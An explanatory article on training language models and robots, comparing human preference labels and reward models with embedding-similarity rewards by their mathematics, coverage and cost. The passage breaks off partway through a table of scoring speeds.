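# Embedding scores and human preference labels as training signals: cost, coverage and quality

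## What is being compared?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a very large body of writing, until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. But a plausible continuation is often a poor answer to a question, so they train the model further, in a stage called post-training. Much of this stage depends on a signal that separates better outputs from worse ones. For arithmetic or code, a program can supply the signal by checking the result. Nobody can write such a check for a clear explanation or a kind tone, and robot builders have the same problem with many physical tasks.

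One training signal is human judgement, where people compare two outputs and pick the better one. The other is a score computed from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network assigns to a text, image or video, so that similar items get similar lists. An output whose list is close to that of a known good answer is probably good too. Checking this takes little computation, but the inference is sometimes wrong.

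The choice between human preference labels and embedding scores depends on the models they train as well as on their price and supply. Price and supply alone make it look like a choice between a few expensive labels and an unlimited number of cheap scores.

### From one choice to a trained model

In *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training, Lambert uses the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence." Response A cites Rayleigh scattering, in which molecules in the air scatter the short blue wavelengths of sunlight more than the longer ones. Response B attributes the color to the way light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". A person reads both and picks A. That choice is one human comparison, or preference label. It records which answer the person preferred, but not by how much.

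Human preference labels usually record a choice between outputs rather than a mark out of ten. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the OpenAI work that brought this method to language models, found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained marks, and that comparisons were almost as useful as marks in synthetic tests. They showed each labeler four outputs at a time to get more information from each reading of the prompt. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, also points out that people can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one.

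A single choice is still weak evidence. On four-way choices, where guessing would produce 25% agreement, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time. They agreed with their hired labelers 38% of the time on the sentiment of a passage and 46% on summaries. The method therefore has to pool thousands of choices, and it does so with a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. Give each item a hidden strength $p$, and assume that the probability of a judge preferring item $i$ to item $j$ is

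$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Strengths have to be positive, which is awkward for a neural network that can output any number. Writing $p = e^{r}$ removes the restriction and turns the formula into

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

Here $r$ is the item's score. If response A has a score of 2 and response B a score of 0, the formula gives about an 88% chance that a person picks A. Scores of 102 and 100 give the same 88%, because only the difference counts. Preference scores therefore have no natural zero, and a score of 2 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

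Scores for two particular sentences would be of little use, since the model will write other sentences tomorrow. Developers therefore train a second network, the reward model, to produce the score from the text. The usual construction takes a language model and adds one small layer that outputs a single number at the end of the response. For every labelled pair, training reduces the quantity

$$-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}).$$

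With the scores above, this loss is about 0.13. If the two scores were swapped, the loss would be about 2.13, and training would push A's score up and B's down. After training on enough pairs, the network learns which features of an answer people tend to prefer, and it can score answers that no person has read.

Then comes reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Its practitioners call the model under training the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over outputs: for the sky prompt it gives some probability to response A, some to response B, and some to every other sentence it could write. The policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored well. Ziegler and colleagues did not use the raw score $r$ for this. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ they used

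$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\rho$ is the model it started as, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write a certain sentence. The logarithm of ten is about 2.3, so that sentence loses $2.3\beta$ of its reward. The average of this log ratio over the policy's own outputs is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

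The penalty limits how far the policy drifts from the starting model, because the reward model learned from that model's outputs and its scores become less reliable further from them. The resulting failure, over-optimisation, also affects embedding scores. The penalty also protects qualities that labelers weren't asked to judge. In the experiments on writing style, people judged only the style, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that developers now tend to use a small fixed $\beta$, and that many recipes for reasoning models, where a program verifies the answer, have no KL term.

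### From one reference answer to a reward

The automatic route starts with the same prompt but also needs a reference answer, which the human route did not. Suppose the reference answer is, "Air scatters blue light from the sun more strongly than red light, so blue reaches the eye from every part of the sky." The policy writes response A. A separate network, the encoder, converts the reference answer and response A into embeddings, and the reward measures how similar the two embeddings are.

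The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows in space:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\| \, \|b\|}.$$

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out their lengths as vectors. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, while (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a similarity of exactly 1, because they point the same way and vector length does not matter. Real embeddings have many more entries (1,280 in the version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used), but the arithmetic is the same. The result can range from -1 to 1, but for text embeddings it falls between 0 and 1 in practice, according to *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), and it tracks meaning only if developers trained the encoder with cosine similarity in mind.

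Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, had a stronger model write one reference answer per prompt, scored a small model's outputs by their cosine similarity to that answer, and trained the small model with the same family of reinforcement learning algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues had used. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, did much the same for translation between Tibetan and Chinese and for Tibetan headlines, but took their reference texts from existing datasets. In both studies, the encoder stayed frozen throughout training. It replaced the reward model and gave the policy a numerical reward in the same way.

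Response A would ordinarily beat response B under such a score because it shares more content with the reference. But a sentence can share the reference's content, have the wrong meaning, and still score high. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of two long sentences about grant funding that differ only by the words "very well". Their embeddings from the SONAR encoder have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one sentence, so that the two contradict each other, raises the similarity to 0.98. One pair and one encoder can't show how often this happens, but the example does show that an answer denying that air scatters blue light could, in principle, get nearly the maximum score. Most people who read the two sky answers would notice that error immediately.

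### Two meanings of "dense"

Advocates of embedding scores often describe them as dense, and the word has two meanings that are easy to run together.

Plashchinsky uses cosine similarity to give every output a graded score. The baseline in those experiments gave a reward of 1 to outputs that passed an exact check and 0 to all others, so a near miss scored the same as gibberish. With cosine similarity, a near miss gets partial credit.

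In robotics and games, the word more often refers to a score at every step *within* an output. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a reward that arrives only when the agent reaches its goal with one that measures, along the way, how far the agent still has to go. Embeddings can supply the second kind. Some encoders place images and sentences in the same space, and *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of reinforcement learning with subgoals, describes using the cosine similarity between a goal in words and the agent's current camera image as a reward, which is recalculated for each new image.

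The sky answer gets a single embedding score for the finished sentence, which doesn't show how much each word contributed. So the score is dense in Plashchinsky's sense but not in the roboticist's. The same is true of the standard reward model, which also scores the whole response. Developers who want step-by-step scores for text can train a process reward model, which, in Lambert's account, learns from labels that mark each reasoning step as correct, neutral or incorrect. Neither meaning of "dense" therefore separates embeddings from human judgement.

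### The fair comparison

Raw preference labels are sparse because someone has to read the outputs, and most outputs are never read. The standard method trains the policy on scores from a reward model rather than directly on the raw labels. Once trained, the reward model can score any output. In the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert describes preference models as trained on pairs of texts to assign a single number to each text.

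In Ziegler and colleagues' style experiments, labelers made 5,000 choices, each among four outputs, so they saw at most 20,000 outputs. The reward model then scored all 2 million outputs used in policy training, about a hundred for each one a labeler had seen. People preferred the resulting model to the original 86% of the time.

The embedding score should be compared with a reward model built from human comparisons, because both are automatic functions that return a number for any output without a person having to read it. Ziegler and colleagues even built their reward model as a simple function of the language model's final embedding. Human choices determine which features affect a reward model's score, whereas for cosine similarity the encoder's earlier training has already determined them, usually for some other purpose such as matching translations.

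The two functions also take different inputs. A reward model needs the prompt and the output, while cosine similarity needs the output and a reference answer. Cosine similarity can therefore grade any number of answers to the sky prompt, but none to a prompt without a reference. It also treats the reference as perfect, since no answer can score higher than an exact copy of it. In the summarisation experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, however, labelers preferred the trained models' summaries to the human-written references. Those models mostly copied whole sentences from the article, though, and some labelers seem to have taken copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

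Human preference data is also a stand-in. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it "the proxy signal we use to tune our models". A reward model combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the labeler's own habits into one number. It can also become less accurate as the policy changes. For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting labels during training and retrained the reward model 19 times, which the simpler style tasks did not require. A frozen encoder needs no new labels, but its mistakes go uncorrected.

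### Where people remain in the automatic route

Plashchinsky presents the embedding reward as requiring "no human annotation", which is accurate for the scoring itself, but people still influence the reference answers used for scoring. If a person writes the reference, that person's idea of a good explanation becomes the target for every output. If a stronger model writes it, somebody chose that model. Plashchinsky chose GPT-4o mini, and acknowledges that the trained model will reproduce GPT-4o mini's systematic errors and biases. Human comparisons may well have shaped those references too, since Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, credits training on human preferences with the success of ChatGPT, which comes from the same company as GPT-4o mini.

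Zhang and colleagues had more to do, because encoders that handle Tibetan well are not readily available. They adapted an existing encoder using pairs of Chinese and Tibetan sentences, then checked it on a small set of sentence pairs with different degrees of equivalence before using it as a reward. For robots, the human contribution can be as little as a phrase stating the goal. Yu and colleagues classify such rewards as "AI-generated" rather than "human-provided", which is a reasonable label for where the number comes from but less informative about who decided what it should measure.

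Both routes use human effort and end in an automatic score, so they can be compared on cost, coverage and quality. Cost is the money, labour and computing needed to give every output produced in training a usable score, including the reference answers and encoders. Coverage is the share of outputs, topics, languages and aspects of quality for which the score is informative. Quality is how often the top-scoring output is the one people would choose, and whether people prefer the model trained on the score.

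## How is a reward computed from embeddings?

Cosine similarity compares two embeddings, but a developer has to decide what to embed and how to turn the result into a reward. Some developers embed a whole answer, each word in it, or the image from a robot's camera. Others train a small network on top of the embedding. The training algorithm may then rescale the rewards before the policy learns from them, which can remove much of the effect of these choices.

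### Comparing whole texts

Plashchinsky embeds the reference answer and the policy's answer and scales both embeddings to length 1, so that their cosine is just their dot product. The reward is

$$R = \big(\max(0, \cos(e_{\text{ref}}, e_{\text{out}}))\big)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \ge 1.$$

The maximum sets the rare negative cosines to zero, but the exponent matters more. With $\alpha = 1$, answers with cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 get rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. With $\alpha = 4$, they get 0.66 and 0.41, so the gap grows from 0.10 to about 0.25, while answers with cosines of 0.3 and 0.2 both get rewards near zero. A large exponent therefore concentrates the reward on answers very close to the reference.

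The formula does not specify an encoder. For tasks with one-word answers, such as naming an antonym, Plashchinsky used Numberbatch, a fixed set of word embeddings. For whole sentences, he used OpenAI's commercial model text-embedding-3-large. A cosine of 0.8 can indicate quite different degrees of similarity in the two encoders.

For Tibetan, Zhang and colleagues reshaped the cosine with a threshold. If $s$ is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ the threshold, then

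$$R_{\text{sim}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le \tau, \\[2pt] \dfrac{s-\tau}{1-\tau} & \text{if } s > \tau. \end{cases}$$

With $\tau = 0.6$, a cosine of 0.8 gives a reward of 0.5, a cosine of 0.9 gives 0.75, and anything at 0.6 or below gives zero. The threshold represents minimal adequacy, which the model had reached after brief supervised training on 5,000 examples. The aim was for reinforcement learning to refine decent translations rather than amplify random differences among bad ones.

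Their encoder places Chinese and Tibetan sentences with the same meaning close together, which makes it useful for translation but also means that an answer mixing the two languages can score well. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second reward, $R_{\text{lang}}$, which is 1 if a simple character check finds only the target language and 0 if it finds a mixture. The total reward is $1.5\,R_{\text{sim}} + 1.0\,R_{\text{lang}}$. In this formula the language check works as a bonus, although they describe it as a hard constraint. A mixed-language answer with $R_{\text{sim}} = 0.9$ gets 1.35, more than the 1.0 for a clean answer at or below the threshold.

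Both versions need a reference answer for every prompt and return one number for the finished output. The formula does not use the prompt. The encoder also compresses the whole answer into a single list of numbers, so a wrong date or a missing "not" affects the reward only to the extent that it changes those numbers.

### Comparing token by token

One way to lose less detail is to keep an embedding for every token (a word or piece of a word). Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) did this in *BERTScore* to evaluate machine translations and image captions. They objected to string-overlap scores such as BLEU. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU ranks "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars" because the first shares more words with the reference, even though the second is closer in meaning.

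BERTScore uses contextual embeddings, in which the same word gets a different list of numbers depending on the sentence around it. The program computes the cosine between every token of the reference and every token of the output, and then matches each token to its most similar counterpart on the other side. Write $x_i$ for the embeddings of the reference tokens and $\hat{x}_j$ for those of the output tokens, all of length 1. Then

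$$R_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i} \max_{j}\, x_i \cdot \hat{x}_j, \qquad P_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{1}{|\hat{x}|}\sum_{j} \max_{i}\, x_i \cdot \hat{x}_j,$$

$$F_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{2\,P_{\text{BERT}}\,R_{\text{BERT}}}{P_{\text{BERT}}+R_{\text{BERT}}}.$$

Here $|x|$ and $|\hat{x}|$ are the numbers of tokens. Recall ($R_{\text{BERT}}$) is low when the output leaves out something in the reference, and precision ($P_{\text{BERT}}$) is low when the output contains something the reference lacks. F1 combines the two.

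Suppose the reference is "blue light scatters" and the output is "blue light scatters and stuff". The best similarities, invented for this example, are 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95 for the three shared words, and 0.50 and 0.45 for the two extra ones. Recall is the average of the first three, about 0.97. Precision is the average of all five, 0.77, and F1 is about 0.86. The padding lowers F1 by lowering precision.

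An optional weighting gives rare words, such as "Rayleigh", more influence than common ones, such as "the". Each token's weight is the negative natural log of the share of reference sentences that contain it. In a set of 1,000 references, a word that occurs in 500 of them has a weight of about 0.7, and a word that occurs in 10 has about 4.6.

The matching is greedy, so several tokens may share the same counterpart, and an output that repeats a good word can keep a high precision. Negation is also a problem, because a single word has little effect on a long average. If twenty tokens have an average best match of 0.95, adding a "not" whose best match is 0.5 lowers precision only to about 0.93. The added word also shifts the embeddings of its neighbours, because these depend on context, but the shift may be small.

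Raw BERTScores also fall in a narrow part of the range from -1 to 1. To make them easier to read, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues computed the average score $b$ of a million randomly paired, unrelated sentences. They then reported $(R_{\text{BERT}}-b)/(1-b)$ in place of $R_{\text{BERT}}$, and rescaled precision and F1 in the same way. This is the Tibetan formula without the floor at zero. It spreads out the scores without changing the ranking of outputs.

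Like the whole-text cosine, BERTScore needs a reference answer and does not take the prompt as input. It computes a similarity for each token, and one could imagine using these to grade parts of an answer, but the usual reward is the final average, one number per output.

### Comparing a goal with what a camera sees

A robot has no reference answer to copy, but somebody can describe the goal. The survey by Yu and colleagues gives the general form of such rewards as

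$$R(s,g) = -d(\phi(s), \psi(g)),$$

where $s$ is now the current state of the robot and its surroundings, $g$ is the goal, $\phi$ and $\psi$ map them into a shared space, and $d$ is a distance in that space. CLIP, a widely used pair of encoders, supplies such a space for pictures and sentences. Its developers trained it on images with captions, so that an image and its own caption get similar embeddings and mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones.

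Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP to train a simulated humanoid. They embedded a written goal, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", once. As the robot moved, they embedded rendered images of it and used the cosine similarity between the image and goal embeddings as the reward. Every state gets its own reward, so this method grades individual steps. One sentence covers the whole task, whereas the text rewards above need a new reference for each prompt.

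An image embedding also reflects the floor, the lighting and everything else in view. To filter some of this out, Rocamonde and colleagues added a description of the ordinary situation, "a humanoid robot". Let $\mathbf{g}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ be the embeddings of the goal, this baseline and the current image, each of length 1, and let $L$ be the line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$. The adjusted reward is

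$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big\|\lambda\,\text{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g}\big\|^2,$$

where $\text{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s}$ is the point on the line closest to $\mathbf{s}$, and $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. At $\lambda = 0$ the projection drops out. Since both remaining vectors have length 1, half their squared distance equals one minus their cosine, and the reward is the plain cosine again. At $\lambda = 1$ only the position along the line from "robot" to "kneeling robot" counts. That would be ideal if the line captured everything relevant, which nobody can be sure of, and most intermediate values worked better than either extreme.

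*Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* tackles the same clutter by scoring changes. That 2023 paper takes the current image embedding minus the embedding of the first image in the episode, and multiplies it with the goal text minus its opposite, for example "close microwave" minus "open microwave":

$$r_i = (F(s_i) - F(s_0)) \cdot (L(x) - L(x_0)).$$

$F$ is the image encoder and $L$ is the text encoder. $s_0$ is the first image and $x_0$ is the opposite instruction. The first image always scores zero, and scenery that stays the same should largely cancel out.

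None of this helps if the encoder represents the image poorly. In one of Rocamonde and colleagues' tests, a small car had to reach the top of a hill. With the simulator's plain line graphics, the CLIP reward peaked in roughly the right place but was a poor guide on the way there. After they added realistic textures to the car and the mountain and used the baseline correction, the reward rose much as the slope did. CLIP also handles spatial relations poorly. A still image doesn't show motion, so a half-open drawer can look the same whether it is opening or closing.

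*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) embeds video instead. It reduces an episode of 128 images to 32 frames and passes them through an encoder pretrained on instructional videos of people doing everyday tasks. The goal can be a sentence or a single demonstration video, even one of a person doing the task in a kitchen. The reward is the dot product of the episode and goal embeddings, given at the last step of the episode, and every earlier step gets zero.

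RoboCLIP can therefore reflect movement, but it scores whole episodes and doesn't show which action helped. Yu and colleagues cite it among methods that make dense rewards possible, whereas Sontakke and colleagues call their own reward sparse, as does *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023). "Sparse" is correct if "dense" means a score at every step. In every version, the reward covers only what the camera shows and the goal mentions, so a robot that slams the drawer shut may score as well as one that closes it gently.

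### Training a scoring head on ratings

A developer who has some ratings can use them to determine which differences between answers affect the reward, instead of relying on the encoder's earlier training. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* because ROUGE and BERTScore often gave nearly the same score to long answers that clearly differed in quality.

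Their scorer, PrefBERT, takes the reference and the output joined into one string, with a separator between them. The encoder, ModernBERT, turns the pair into a single embedding $h$. One more layer turns $h$ into a score:

$$\hat{r} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The weights $w$ determine how much each entry of the embedding counts, $b$ is a constant that training also adjusts, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Each training example includes a rating from 1 to 5 of the output's quality compared with the reference. A rating of 4 becomes $(4-1)/4 = 0.75$, and training reduces the squared difference between this target and the prediction. If PrefBERT predicts 0.60, the squared error is 0.0225.

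The training set had about 19,000 examples from two collections, Prometheus-preference and MOCHA. Prometheus-preference consists mostly of long free-form answers rated on qualities such as emotional intelligence, while MOCHA contains ratings of correctness. Li, Chang and colleagues describe the ratings as human, but the same formula could also use ratings from a stronger model.

This puts PrefBERT between the two kinds of supervision. Like a reward model, it learns from judgements of quality, but it uses ratings instead of comparisons and takes the reference as input instead of the prompt. It therefore needs a reference for every prompt and cannot check whether the reference itself answers the question. Because the encoder processes both texts together, the network can learn to lower the score for a contradiction even when most of the words agree, provided that the raters marked contradictions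 down. Qualities that the raters disregarded will have little systematic effect on the score. PrefBERT, too, returns one number per finished output.

### What the training algorithm does with the score

A reward of 0.84 is good if the policy usually gets 0.6 on that prompt, but poor if it usually gets 0.9. Reinforcement learning therefore uses the advantage, which is how much better an output did than expected. Plashchinsky used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant without that network, which samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares them with one another. GRPO has become a common choice for language models. Zhang and colleagues used it with eight outputs per prompt in the Tibetan work, and Li, Chang and colleagues used four.

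If the rewards in a group are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of output $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The numerator shows whether the output's reward was above the group's average, and the denominator, the standard deviation, measures the spread of the group's rewards. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Lambert points out that the usual form of GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, so the filler words in a good answer get as much credit as its content.

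If four answers to the question about the sky have cosines of 0.82, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.88, the mean is 0.85 and the differences from it are -0.03, -0.01, 0.01 and 0.03. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, about 0.0224, gives advantages of -1.34, -0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Four answers with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have the same advantages, because the differences from the mean and the standard deviation are both ten times as large.

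(This uses the standard deviation as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it out, dividing by the number of outputs. Some formulas divide by one less, as *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does when it standardises scores from comparisons. The advantages are then about ±1.16 and ±0.39, again for both groups.)

The same arithmetic cancels any linear rescaling. Replace each reward $r$ by $ar + c$, with $a$ positive. The constant $c$ disappears when one subtracts the mean, and $a$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator. BERTScore's baseline correction therefore makes no difference under GRPO, and neither does the Tibetan threshold as long as every output in the group lies above it. Clipping and powers are not linear, so they do change the advantages:

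| How the four cosines become rewards | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.82, 0.84, 0.86, 0.88 | -1.34, -0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Linear rescaling, $(s-0.8)/0.2$ | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | -1.34, -0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Threshold at $\tau = 0.85$ | 0, 0, 0.07, 0.20 | -0.82, -0.82, 0.00, 1.63 |
| Power, $\alpha = 2$ | 0.67, 0.71, 0.74, 0.77 | -1.33, -0.46, 0.44, 1.35 |
| Power, $\alpha = 10$ | 0.14, 0.17, 0.22, 0.28 | -1.24, -0.53, 0.35, 1.43 |

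The threshold erases the difference between the two worst answers and gives the third an advantage of zero. If all four fell below it, every reward would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. Raising the scores to a power has little effect when they span a range as short as 0.82 to 0.88, because the curve there is almost a straight line and normalisation removes any linear change. On the wider group, from 0.2 to 0.8, $\alpha = 2$ is enough to shift the advantages to -1.14, -0.62, 0.26 and 1.50. So under GRPO an exponent has the least effect on tightly clustered scores, where a developer might most want to spread them out. PPO with a learned prediction of the reward, as in Plashchinsky's runs, does not by itself divide by the group's standard deviation.

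Whether this is harmful depends on whether a gap of 0.02 reflects a real difference in quality. In the grant-funding example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, negation raised the similarity by 0.02. A gap of that size can therefore favour an answer that contradicts the reference, and GRPO would push the policy towards that answer at full strength. But if an encoder's scores all fall in a narrow band, real differences in quality may amount to only a few hundredths, and the division usefully magnifies them. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) defends normalisation on roughly these grounds, arguing that it emphasises the differences among outputs for the same prompt and so keeps the training signal reliable even when rewards are sparse. However, the formula magnifies noise in the same way as real differences.

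The danger is smaller when a program marks answers as right or wrong. If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, the rewards are equal and the advantages are zero. If the rewards differ, at least one answer passed the check and at least one failed. Embedding scores almost never tie exactly, so nearly every group produces a full-size update, even when a person would see no difference between the answers. This is clearest in groups of two, where normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes. The advantages are then +1 and -1 however close the two rewards were.

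Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this problem the "illusory advantage". They found it in image generation, with reward models that gave nearly identical scores to similar images, so it isn't specific to embedding similarity. They show that, ignoring the other terms of the objective, the size of the update is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards. GRPO usually adds the KL penalty as a separate term, which isn't divided by the standard deviation. Normalisation therefore lets a reward gap of 0.02 push against the penalty as hard as a gap of 0.2, whereas without it the penalty would restrain the effect of the smaller gap much more.

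The proposed remedy is to have a model compare the images in pairs and to use each image's win rate, the share of the others that it beats, as its reward. Four images in a clear order get win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. After normalisation these become -1.34, -0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same advantages that the four cosines produced, so in a case like this the method doesn't make the update any smaller. It helps only if the pairwise model orders the images more reliably than the scores did. That is plausible for images of similar quality, which are usually easier to compare than to score individually.

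A simpler option is to subtract the mean and skip the division. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, on the grounds that dividing amplifies the noise in dense rewards, by which they mean graded scores for whole outputs. The four cosines then give advantages of only ±0.03 and ±0.01, a tenth of what the wider group gives. The choice of scale also matters again, because rescaling the cosines with $(s-0.8)/0.2$ makes every advantage, and the reward's strength relative to the KL penalty, five times as large.

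## What does each kind of supervision cost?

Developers pay for some parts of a reward once and for others with every new prompt or output. On the human route, let $n$ be the number of comparisons, $p_c$ the price of each, $T$ the cost of training the reward model, $N$ the number of outputs the policy produces during training, and $s_{\text{RM}}$ the cost of running the reward model on one output. The bill is

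$$C_{\text{human}} = n\,p_c + T + N s_{\text{RM}}.$$

On the embedding route, let $m$ be the number of different prompts, $p_{\text{ref}}$ the price of one reference answer, and $s_{\text{emb}}$ the cost of embedding one text. Then

$$C_{\text{emb}} = m\,p_{\text{ref}} + (m+N)\,s_{\text{emb}}.$$

The second term has $m+N$ because the references need embeddings too. Both formulas leave out the cost of generating the outputs and updating the policy, which is the same either way.

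The comparisons and the reward model are normally large one-off costs, although Ziegler and colleagues kept buying labels during their summary experiments. A developer who doubles the number of prompts can keep the same reward model, provided the new prompts resemble the ones people judged. An embedding score costs almost nothing to set up, but every new prompt needs its own reference, so the cost grows with the number of prompts.

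### What people charge for a comparison

Estimates of the cost of a human-labelled preference pair run from \$0.10 to more than \$1. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of open reward models, puts it at \$0.10 to \$0.70. Each pair took an annotator between ten seconds and five minutes. Some annotators were unpaid authors, so a company that pays all its annotators may spend well over \$0.10 per pair.

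*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses a cost of \$1.30 per sample. The figure comes from dividing the crowdworker bill for a 2022 dataset, at least \$60,000, by the number of samples, which gives \$1.30 to \$1.55. That project paid people to hold adversarial conversations with a model, which is probably more work than choosing between two finished answers, so \$1.30 may be too high for a simple comparison.

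A simpler task gives a rough lower bound. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), three crowdworkers marked the opinions expressed in each short text, for a total of £0.41 per text including platform fees, or about 14 pence per judgement. None of these projects priced an expert's comparison, but five minutes of a specialist's time at an assumed \$60 an hour would cost \$5.

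Human labels also take time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than 20 annotators, who produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At that rate, 10,000 comparisons would take about a month. The crowdworkers in the sentiment study finished each batch within two days, while students working for course credit needed several weeks.

Large buyers purchase labels in bulk. Lambert describes a typical contract for human data as costing about \$500,000, with much of the first batches thrown out while the buyer and the vendor work out what they want. If a buyer discards a third of the labels, the price per usable label rises by half. Vendors have limited capacity and prefer big budgets and well-known customers, so small teams have to use crowdsourcing platforms or their own staff.

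### What a model charges for a label or a reference

A language model can do the comparing instead. In Banerjee and colleagues' pipeline, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote conversations and two candidate answers for each. A 32-billion-parameter model then compared the two answers 32 times, with the answers in random order, and the majority vote became the label. At commercial prices from July 2026, a finished pair cost \$0.0102 for general helpfulness and \$0.0194 for summaries. Nearly all of this was spent on judging, which for helpfulness cost \$1,052.67 in total, compared with \$15.56 for writing the conversations. A single vote per pair would have cost about \$0.0003, but the labels would have been less stable.

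The price depends heavily on the model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* estimates a cost of at most \$0.0025 per example for a model the researchers run themselves, and about \$0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial model. The crowdworkers cost about as much as GPT-5.2 Pro.

Cheaper labels save money only if the model learns as much from them. Early work did not settle whether it does. According to Banerjee and colleagues, *RLAIF* (2023) compared equal numbers of human and AI labels, which ignores the price difference, while *AlpacaFarm* (2023) used simulated annotators mainly to make research cheaper. Banerjee and colleagues instead gave both sources the same budget. \$1,000 buys 769 human-labelled pairs or about 98,000 AI-labelled ones. They trained with Direct Preference Optimization, which fits the policy directly to the pairs, so $T$ and $N s_{\text{RM}}$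 drop out of the cost.

At every budget up to \$1,000, AI-labelled pairs did at least as well as human-labelled ones on helpfulness. At \$13,000, the best human-labelled dataset beat the best AI-labelled result for two of the three models. On summaries, human labels never caught up with AI labels. Banerjee and colleagues confirmed that these patterns hold for human prices from \$1.00 to \$1.60 per pair, but the *Skywork-Reward-V2* range starts far below that. At \$0.10 each, the 10,000 human-labelled pairs would cost \$1,000 instead of \$13,000, and human data would do better on helpfulness at equal cost for those two models. Annotators who follow detailed guidelines, as that dataset's did, would hardly work for so little, but the result depends on the price.

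The comparison has other limits. A language model judged which outputs were better, and it agreed with the two human checkers on 66% to 78% of comparisons. The models also learned to imitate the preferred answers before learning from the comparisons, so some of the gain may have come from the text of the answers rather than the labels. Free human judgements can be worse than either source. In one of the datasets, preferences are inferred from votes on Reddit comments, and training on it left all three models worse than their untrained starting point.

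Reference answers are cheaper still when a model writes them. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models with BLEU, a string-overlap score, and collected references for 50,000 prompts from several commercial models. The references cost \$237 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, \$92.40 from o4-mini and \$23.08 from DeepSeek-V3, or about 0.05 to 0.5 cents each. References from an experimental version of Gemini were free, but they took 45 hours to collect, compared with 15 for Claude, and produced the weakest model.

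Embedding these texts adds very little to the cost. OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-large*, which Plashchinsky used to encode whole sentences, costs \$0.13 per million tokens, and *text-embedding-3-small* costs \$0.02. A 300-token answer therefore costs about \$0.00004 to embed with the large encoder and \$0.000006 with the small one.

Human-written references are expensive because writing a good answer takes much longer than choosing one. If a specialist needs fifteen minutes and earns \$40 an hour, each reference costs \$10, about two thousand times the price of one written by Claude.

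### How fast are the scores?

Chang and colleagues report that BLEU can score outputs up to 48 times faster than an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They timed each method on a single example and averaged 100 runs. The last column applies their averages to 40,000 outputs, scored one after another:

| Method | Time per output | Time for 40,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, SacreBLEU version | 0.0008 s | 32 seconds |
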